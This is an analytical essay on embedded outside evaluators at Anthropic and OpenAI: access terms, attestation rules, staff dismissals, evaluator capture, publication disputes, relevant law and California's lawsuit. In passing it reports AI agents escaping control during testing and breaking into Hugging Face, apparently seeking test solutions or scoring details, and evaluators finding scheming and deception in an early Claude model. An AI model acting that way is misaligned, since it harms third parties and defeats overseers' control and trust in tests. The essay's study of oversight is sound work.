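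Some outsiders think six people are far too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that a team with an employee's access also receives as many documents as an employee, and will spend most of its capacity keeping up with them. Based on his experience of security audits in large organisations, he expects real findings in the areas the team has time to examine and false reassurance about the rest. He is probably right that six people can't cover the whole company, but staff who are allowed to speak freely can save them a lot of reading by telling them where to look.

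### OpenAI and its four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. The company says it gives each assessor some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what the evaluation needs. ITPro quotes the list, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work.

Apollo Research will have access to selected models, training records, reports of flagged behaviour and researchers who can provide context. It has turned its questions about subversion into four claims to assess. One, as Zvi quotes it, is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A claim this definite is useful to an evaluator because a single clear counterexample would refute it.

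METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and take samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges that this is "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal". A broader study of OpenAI's monitors depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

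Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI applies after a model's main training. The two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how test results affect release decisions. Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

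Von Arx said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. That fits OpenAI's descriptions, which mention researchers who can provide context in the cases of Apollo Research and Transluce, but list only records and model versions for METR. METR's staff may well talk to engineers anyway, since it is hard to work on a training run for weeks without doing so.

She also complained that none of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. Those messages would be valuable because staff write them to one another without an evaluator in mind. A researcher may write "this looks wrong to me" on the day of a test and have forgotten it by the time anyone interviews her. The company has a reason to refuse, since the channels also contain personal remarks and unrelated secrets, but it could let assessors search only the channels of the teams they are examining.

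The agreements with METR at Anthropic and with Apollo Research at OpenAI both involve a team of six, which makes them easy to compare:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice |
| Who may talk to the team | Staff, on the same terms as with a colleague in alignment risk | Staff whom OpenAI has approved. The team must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
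| What the company may hold back | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Information it withholds for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property |
| Publication | No veto. Redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | Two reports. OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the team may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

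The two agreements are fairly similar on publication but differ greatly on who may talk. At Anthropic, an employee can approach METR unless the subject is excluded, while at OpenAI the conversation needs clearance unless the employee is already on a list. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. But an assessor has to know whom to ask for, and she may never have heard of the most useful person. If that person approaches her, OpenAI will learn of it before they can discuss anything substantive.

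Anthropic has largely kept the September pledges, though only for six people from one organisation, and OpenAI has not. As evidence about OpenAI, Zvi cites the short terms, the lack of Slack and the restricted conversations, and adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also thinks that the projects are worthwhile, that the partners are credible, and that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of it.

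OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, whose looser wording the programme could plausibly satisfy. It replied to critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Anthropic had also noted the lack of standards in September. That lack explains why the two companies' terms differ, but not why OpenAI's terms fall short of a promise it had made two months earlier.

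### When an employee tells an assessor something

Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team stopped using a test after the model began to fail it. Apollo could look for the test in the company's records and publish her account if the records confirm it. If they don't, Apollo can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it has to leave out what the engineer said.

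There are good reasons for such a rule. The engineer could be mistaken, or the team might have dropped the test because it had a bug, so checking protects readers from rumour. It is also worse for a company to sign a false statement than to fail to volunteer a fact. Apollo can still use an unpublished remark as a lead, which may be the remark's greatest value.

The rule works badly for facts that exist only in people's memories. If a manager tells a team over lunch to stop looking into a problem, there will be no record. OpenAI itself would have to attest to the embarrassing fact, and it might honestly be unable to establish what the manager said. The public would learn that the company had declined to attest to something, but not whether it was trivial or alarming.

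Asking for an attestation can also expose the source. If Apollo has interviewed eight people and only two of them worked on the test, OpenAI can infer from a question about the test that one of those two probably talked. Apollo could reduce this risk by sending its requests in batches that mix facts from interviews with facts from documents. It could also wait until it has interviewed everyone who worked on the test. Both precautions would take up some of the four months Apollo has.

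Readers could interpret a refusal better if Apollo reported how many attestations it had requested and how many OpenAI had declined. Two refusals out of forty would look like ordinary caution, while twenty would suggest that the company did not want its employees' accounts published. OpenAI has published protocols for attestation and for resolving disputes with its assessors, and these counts would reveal little confidential information.

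### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with assessors, it dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson described to CNBC (2026) as "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors. According to Zvi, all three were safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in.

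The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The two accounts could even describe the same conduct, if an employee sent an evaluator something he considered necessary for her work but the company considered off limits. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and employees who act in good faith can still break a legitimate rule.

The dispute could reduce candour whichever account is true. Other employees know that people who worked with evaluators have lost their jobs, but they probably don't know exactly what those people did, because privacy and the prospect of a lawsuit give an employer reason to withhold the details. Staff who are unsure what they are allowed to say will tend to say less than they could. Even if all three dismissals were justified, an employee who has permission to discuss a training run may answer only the question put to her and leave out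 a remark that would have given the evaluator something to follow up.

Balesni wrote that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak and worried that their personal phones would be searched. This is second-hand testimony from a man in dispute with the company, and it doesn't establish how many people felt that way. Such fear can do damage even if few people feel it, because those who know about the worst problems have the most reason to be afraid.

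The effect on interviews can be large. Ten interviews have an 89 per cent chance of revealing a problem known to one in five staff only if everyone who knows about it mentions it. If only a quarter of them do, the chance falls to about 40 per cent. The evaluator can't use her notes to tell which situation she is in, because in both cases they may record ten friendly conversations in which nobody raised a concern. If the company also chose the ten people, the lack of concerns is even weaker evidence that there is no problem.

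All three dismissed researchers later criticised the November agreements, saying they make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. Balesni added that in the week he left, he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why the company was negotiating over this after Altman's promise, and that nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI could repair some of the damage without conceding anything about the dismissals. It could publish examples of what staff may tell an assessor without asking, what they must clear first and what they may never share, and promise not to punish anyone who follows the list. Private interviews of the kind METR proposed would also help, if the company doesn't learn who said what. Law can protect employees who report wrongdoing, but most of what an evaluator wants to hear is closer to "we never worked out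 why that number changed" than to an accusation. People will say such things only if doing so feels routine.

### Living with the bank

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they reach the public. An examiner there learns which trading desk is growing and which risk manager the traders ignore, and she can stop someone in a corridor to ask what a line in a report means. She acquires interactional expertise this way. The comparison is good, but banking also shows how such an arrangement can go wrong.

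In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the largest American banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how its supervision had failed before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed employees and reported that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, which made them less forceful in looking for problems and following them up. The team also reported that employees were reluctant to contradict their superiors. One person told the team of seeing examiners captured by a bank within three weeks, meaning that they had come to share its point of view.

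The report relied on interviews conducted after a disaster, when everyone knew what the supervisors had missed, and it didn't compare resident examiners with examiners who stayed outside, so it can't show that working inside the banks caused the deference. But the explanation is plausible, because an examiner who needs a banker's help every day has a reason to stay on good terms with him. As she learns the bank's language, she may also pick up its sense of which risks are normal and stop noticing things she would have noticed in her first week.

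A later dispute suggests that pressure can also come from an examiner's own employer. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had assigned to Goldman Sachs, after about seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied that this was why it dismissed her, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. If her account is right, she remained independent of the bank, but her colleagues deferred to it.

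AI evaluators are in a weaker position than bank examiners in some ways. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's books and report to an agency that can issue orders and impose fines. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, so it has more reason to worry about the relationship than an examiner the bank can't send away. Krell adds that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process.

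Outsiders can more easily check whether AI evaluators have been too lenient than whether bank examiners have. Banking supervisors keep most of their findings about individual banks confidential, so outsiders can rarely see whether an examiner has been too gentle. METR can publish its reasoning, and other researchers can point out where it gave the company the benefit of the doubt. How well they can do this depends on how much of the evidence is left after redaction.

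Short stays may not prevent deference. If capture can set in within three weeks, Transluce's six weeks are long enough for it but may be too short to learn how OpenAI works. Four months might be long enough for both. Evaluators learn more in longer engagements, so it makes more sense to keep these and look for signs of deference than to keep evaluators at a distance.

One way to check whether an evaluator has grown too used to a company's staff is to compare her drafts. If a criticism softens between the first draft and the last, she should be able to name the new evidence that changed her mind. METR could do this in March 2026, when it downgraded an objection because Anthropic had supplied details of its scan of training tasks. An evaluator who can say only that the staff explained their thinking and seemed sensible may have learned something or may just have got used to them. A colleague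 who has never met the staff is better able to judge which. At METR, that colleague would have to work from a redacted draft because of the information barrier around the team of six.

Rotation would also help. If METR replaced two of the six every six months, each member would stay for eighteen months, and four people who knew the company could always teach the newcomers its vocabulary. The newcomers would still find some of it strange, and they should write down what puzzles them before anyone explains it.

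## What reaches the public and what follows from it

Regulators, judges and voters rarely talk to an evaluator. They read her report or, more often, a press release or news story about it, which usually leaves out some of her findings.

### What gets lost on the way

When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its AI agents. It had told the state's investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A researcher using public reports would have known of about a third of them. Unlike an evaluator, the state's attorney general can demand answers by subpoena.

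Public statements can also easily lose qualifications. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". Someone who heard only his remark could easily think there had been 80 such break-ins, which nobody has alleged.

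*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a press release from Pennsylvania's attorney general, contains a more serious error. It says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the main model in the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI was still testing. A legislator who relied on the press release might propose requiring outside tests before every release, but such a law would not have prevented the attack.

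Hugging Face's investigators and METR explained the agents' motive differently, and both hedged their conclusions. According to IBTimes UK, Hugging Face's investigators believed the agent was looking for test material, including reference solutions. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. A reader who sees only one explanation, without the hedge, will probably take the motive as settled.

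Questions that nobody examined are the hardest to notice. Goyal and colleagues point out that the outside investigation of the break-in covered seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on beforehand. People who hear that independent researchers investigated may assume they looked at everything important. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, wrote in September that the public still did not know whether the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board had heard about earlier failures of the test environment. Investigators could prevent some of this misunderstanding by starting the summary with a list of the main questions they did not examine, so that journalists see it.

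### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published on 13 October. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in some of the talks.

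The companies feared evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both companies objected to parts of Reuters' description. Anthropic said that familiar evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information rather than approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

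More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even when nobody says so.

The report on the Hugging Face break-in supports her point. OpenAI redacted non-public information from it, and METR and Redwood Research changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing the company's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this concern had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted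 the report.

Even when a contract removes the company's veto over publication, an evaluator may soften her criticism because she hopes to return next year. She would have less reason to do so if the law guaranteed her access, since the company could not then refuse to have her back for criticizing it.

Both sides accept that some information should stay secret, so much of the dispute is about who decides what to withhold. Reuters' sources noted that what a company regards as valuable intellectual property can also be evidence about risk. A model's architecture is one example. If the company has the final say, it can remove the evidence for a criticism without changing the criticism itself. If the evaluator has the final say, it could mistakenly publish a secret, and the company couldn't make it secret again. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the full version and judge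 whether the public one is fair. The public still wouldn't know what the removed passages said, but someone other than the two parties would have checked them.

### How a lay reader can judge between experts

Suppose that an evaluator calls a developer's safety argument weak and the developer defends it. Most readers can't repeat the tests. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust without becoming an expert herself. He proposed five kinds of evidence:

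- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- whether other experts agree with one of them
- how other experts rate their competence, including through formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their records of being right or wrong

In May 2026, METR and Anthropic disagreed over the staff survey that Anthropic used as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. METR judged the survey inadequate as evidence, although it agreed that the risk was very low. A lay reader therefore has to decide who was right about it.

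**Arguments.** Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can know whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can too. Most claims about a model's hidden reasoning are esoteric. But METR pointed out that the survey's lowest answer covered every chance below 50 per cent, and that Anthropic had followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk. A reader needs no knowledge of AI to understand why either problem could make the result unreliable.

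When the arguments are too technical for a novice to judge, Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves objections unanswered. This evidence is indirect because the novice is judging the experts, not the subject. Goldman warns against relying on quick, smooth answers, since training in debate can produce those. METR's earlier review, in March, gives some indirect evidence for both sides. Anthropic revised its report, and METR then dropped several objections, which suggests that the criticisms had substance and that the company could answer some of them.

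**Agreement.** A second expert adds evidence only if she might have noticed a mistake by the first. Let *H* be the claim that a model is dangerous, and let *X* and *Y* be the events that the first and second experts say so. The strength of their combined testimony is

P(*X*, *Y* | *H*) / P(*X*, *Y* | not *H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)]

The two factors measure what the first expert contributes and what the second adds. Suppose a reader initially gives *H* a 50 per cent chance. The first expert calls a model dangerous 80 per cent of the time when it is and 20 per cent when it isn't, so her warning raises the reader's estimate to 80 per cent. An equally good expert who reached the same view independently would raise it to about 94 per cent. But if the second expert repeats the first 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the first is right,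 the second factor is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 and the estimate stays at 80 per cent.

Ten commentators who read METR's review and agree with it may therefore give very little extra support to METR's opinion about any evidence they haven't seen. A survey specialist who examined the wording herself would give more, because she could have concluded that METR was wrong.

Frontier AI evaluation has no equivalent of a medical license to help readers judge who is qualified. Anthropic's repeated invitations to METR are weak evidence that it considers METR competent, because a company may also prefer a reviewer it finds easy to work with.

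**Interests.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 5 per cent of studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38 per cent of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations. Part of the gap could arise because companies sponsor research on drugs they expect to do well, but it is large enough to justify caution.

Anthropic benefits commercially if people believe its models are safe. METR depended on Anthropic for access, and the company could have vetoed the May review, so METR had a reason to be gentle. METR's criticism of the survey is more credible because it went against that interest, while its agreement that the risk was very low deserves a little less weight. Goldman also warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding. METR and other AI evaluators get more attention and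 money when AI seems dangerous, which would bias them toward overstating the risk.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens. Forecasts about rare disasters are much harder to check. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent a year and an evaluator puts it at 5 per cent. A year without a catastrophe favours the developer's estimate by only 0.999 / 0.95, or about 1.05 to 1. After ten such years the ratio would be about 1.65 to 1, which is still weak evidence.

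In 2025 METR questioned one of Anthropic's answers about training, and Anthropic then found evidence against that answer. But METR's March 2026 review repeated a mistaken account of the survey. Smaller, short-term predictions, such as how often a fault will occur in the next three months, are more useful. If evaluators and developers both published more of them, readers would have better records to compare.

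On the survey, a lay reader has good reason to side with METR, mostly because she can assess the important objections without expertise. She can learn much less from the five tests about how large the risk really was. Goldman thinks novices can sometimes establish who the experts are, but that their situation is often daunting. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and doubts that methods like these tests reliably lead people to better justified judgements.

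### What the law asks of developers

A regulator that can legally demand evidence doesn't have to judge by reputation. EU law goes further than California's in giving regulators this power. The EU AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). The Code also commits signatories to use independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions: when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the company searched early and found nobody qualified.

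The results go to the AI Office in a model report. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model and require the company to give them access, so it doesn't have to rely on an evaluator the company chose.

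California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, say how far they involved outside evaluators. A developer could comply by saying it involved none. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as breaking it.

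| | Outside examination | Who gets the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Signatories commit to outside evaluation, with exceptions | AI Office, with a public summary where needed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Developers disclose how far they used it | The public | $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Signatories promise to use an outside auditor or evaluator | Not specified | None |

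SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise little, because they can't break commitments they haven't made. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The scoring involved judgement, and it measured what companies put in writing, which may differ from what they do. Even so, the scores show that the frameworks contain little an auditor could hold a company to.

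OpenAI has two frameworks. The older one includes working with third parties on evaluations. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI published a narrower one in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, and that framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. The group points out that OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 for breaking the narrower framework. OpenAI still applies the older one, but it can withdraw that public promise more easily than one a state can enforce.

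SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Goyal and colleagues say the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger this duty, because the law defines such incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents harmed a real company during an evaluation, so a definition based on who suffered the harm would have covered the break-in.

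New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days. A repeated violation can cost a developer up to $3 million.

Other proposals would give audits a larger role. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage if a state-approved private body certified them. This incentive could attract companies that would resist a compulsory audit, but it would also give them a reason to seek the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency. Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier developers.

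### Protection for people who speak

A legal duty to disclose works better if employees can safely report that their company has broken it. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

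SB 53 does not list outside evaluators as recipients, so it doesn't clearly protect an engineer who tells METR about an abandoned test, even though she may be doing the public a service. She could take the same information to the attorney general if it points to a serious enough danger. When Bonta's office sued OpenAI, it asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But few people would report an unexplained test result to a prosecutor.

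Legislators could add to the list evaluators who work under an agreement with the developer. The company's secrets would still have some protection, because the evaluators have already promised to keep them. Until then, employees depend on the company's assurances. The three dismissals at OpenAI in October, whatever the reasons for them, show why employees might want legal protection.

### The White House accord

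The one-page accord that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed in September 2026 has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but Reuters reported that the accord includes no instructions for carrying out the reviews. The signatories also promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. NPR reported that the accord was a sign that there would be no government regulation for now.

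CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* lists other open questions, including who pays the evaluators, what access they get and who they report to. Trump praised the executives for "tremendous self-policing". In Bovens's terms, the accord names an actor and an examiner but no forum, so nobody has the job of objecting if a company hires a weak auditor and ignores the findings.

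The accord might still gain some legal force indirectly. A company that advertises its compliance with a pledge while ignoring it could face a claim under state consumer law, which punishes businesses that mislead the public. California is using a similar argument against OpenAI.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it maintained strict control and constant monitoring. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has ruled on these allegations.

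The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Both claims rest on general rules that long predate frontier AI.

OpenAI told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had found. It said it had strengthened its safeguards, engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical and independent reports. The company is using outside examination as part of its defence. Inviting investigators in counts in its favour, but it doesn't answer the state's claim that OpenAI should have prevented the attack.

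The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation would together owe $400,000. But courts can also count each misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson in a case about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. The state also asks the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order it to change its practices. That order could matter most for safety, since a judge might require particular safeguards and punish the company for ignoring them.

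A lawsuit can also force a company to answer questions. The attorney general says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has shared information and will continue to. If the case proceeds, the state can ask the court to order the company to hand over documents and can question employees under oath, neither of which METR's investigators had the power to do.

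Lawsuits can make companies less open, though. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own admissions, and lawyers at other developers may now advise their clients to write less down and tell evaluators less. Courts could reduce this effect by counting prompt disclosure in a company's favor and concealment against it when they set penalties.

Private plaintiffs can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, including companies that the state has chosen not to sue. They must show that they themselves lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofit organisations seek a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, citing a series of incidents, including one in which an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia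 police.

### Has an outside finding changed a release?

In a few documented cases, developers changed a model or its safeguards after outsiders found problems. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK and US government institutes with finding problems that developers fixed before launch. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the US institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The UK institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

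The best-known warning against a release came from Apollo Research, which tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice in its safety document and released a later version in which it believed it had largely fixed the problem. The finding was useful, but it is hard to say how much it changed, because developers routinely improve early versions before release and Anthropic's own staff had noticed similar problems.

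An outside evaluator's doubts don't necessarily delay a release. In early 2026 Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it lacked the time to do one properly, and the model went on sale days later.

OpenAI has formally delayed models, but at the request of an internal body. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company about "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more information had delayed a model in practice on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain reports that he recalled no pushback. The public doesn't know which models these were, or whether an outside evaluator's findings played any part.

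Asking whether the developer could have refused helps distinguish a consequence that a forum imposed from a change the developer chose to make.

| What happened | What changed | Could the developer have refused? |
|---|---|---|
| METR questioned Anthropic's account of training in 2025 | Anthropic corrected its risk report | Yes, though METR could have criticised it publicly |
| The US institute found flaws in ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI fixed them | Yes |
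| Apollo Research warned against an early Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic released a later version | Yes |
| OpenAI's safety committee asked for delays | OpenAI delayed two models | Probably not, because the committee can halt a release |
| California sued OpenAI | Nothing by court order yet | Not if the court issues an order |

Voluntary changes can make people just as safe as compulsory ones, since fixing a security flaw removes it whether or not the developer was required to act. But a developer is most likely to cooperate when the fix is easy, so a few quick fixes are weak evidence of what it would do if an evaluator's finding threatened a major launch. Publicity can make refusing more damaging to the developer, provided the evaluator is allowed to publish and readers understand the finding.

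The committee's power comes partly from 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when OpenAI restructured in 2025. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when making safety and security decisions. Another lets the committee require safeguards or stop a release. The group Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can use these powers fully. The committee's members work part time, and the group found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Kolter is the only member of the Foundation's board who doesn't also sit on the board of the company it oversees.

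This committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings. If the findings are serious, the committee could stop a release without waiting for a court or a new law, but the public might not hear why. The public learned of the committee's first two formal delays because a lawyer asked Kolter about them in a lawsuit.

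## Who checks the evaluators

Evaluators make mistakes, and they can also go easy on a company they depend on or mishandle what it entrusts to them. In Bovens's terms, an evaluator is an actor as well as an examiner, so somebody should be able to question it and impose consequences. At present a government institute answers to ministers, a nonprofit to its board and donors, and a consulting firm to its shareholders and clients. None of these overseers specialises in judging the quality of evaluations. The developer is best placed to punish an evaluator, because it can decline to invite the evaluator back, but it has more reason to do so after a harsh report than after a careless but friendly one.

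### Who pays and who can withdraw access

METR relies on donors and does not accept payment for its model evaluations or risk assessments. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists. In August 2026, METR said it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

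With this money, METR doesn't depend on developers for pay, but it still needs their cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. NPR reported that METR has disclosed that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". The free use is worth a lot. In 2026, a thief used one of METR's accounts for about three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, all donated by a developer.

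METR relies heavily on the access AI companies give it. Of the 15 model evaluation reports it had listed by September 2026, 12 were done in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. If both American companies stopped cooperating, METR could still test the products they sell, but it would lose access to the unreleased models and internal records that its most useful work depends on. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

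METR also has personal ties to AI companies. It works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and it has disclosed that people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This addresses the concern about money, but friendships can also make an evaluator less critical.

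Accenture's ties to Anthropic are commercial. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide reported. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A damaging report about Claude could therefore be awkward for the evaluators' colleagues who are helping clients adopt it. NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed this conflict.

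| | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the evaluation | Donors | Anthropic |
| What else ties it to Anthropic | Free use of models, access to unreleased ones, personal relationships | A joint business group, heavy use of Claude Code |
| What it would lose if Anthropic ended the work | Much of its evidence | Fees, and perhaps other business |
| Size | Fewer than 50 full-time staff | About 799,000 people |

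Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Even if Anthropic paid its whole $1 billion to Accenture, the firm as a whole could afford to lose the money, because $200 million a year is about 0.3 per cent of the roughly $70 billion in annual revenue that Accenture reports.

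The people writing the report may feel differently, because a client that hardly matters to a large firm can matter a lot to one office. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. This was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was the largest client of the Houston office that audited it. Enron collapsed the following year after revelations that its accounts had hidden large debts, and Andersen did not survive the scandal.

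### The evaluators' letter and the developers' replies

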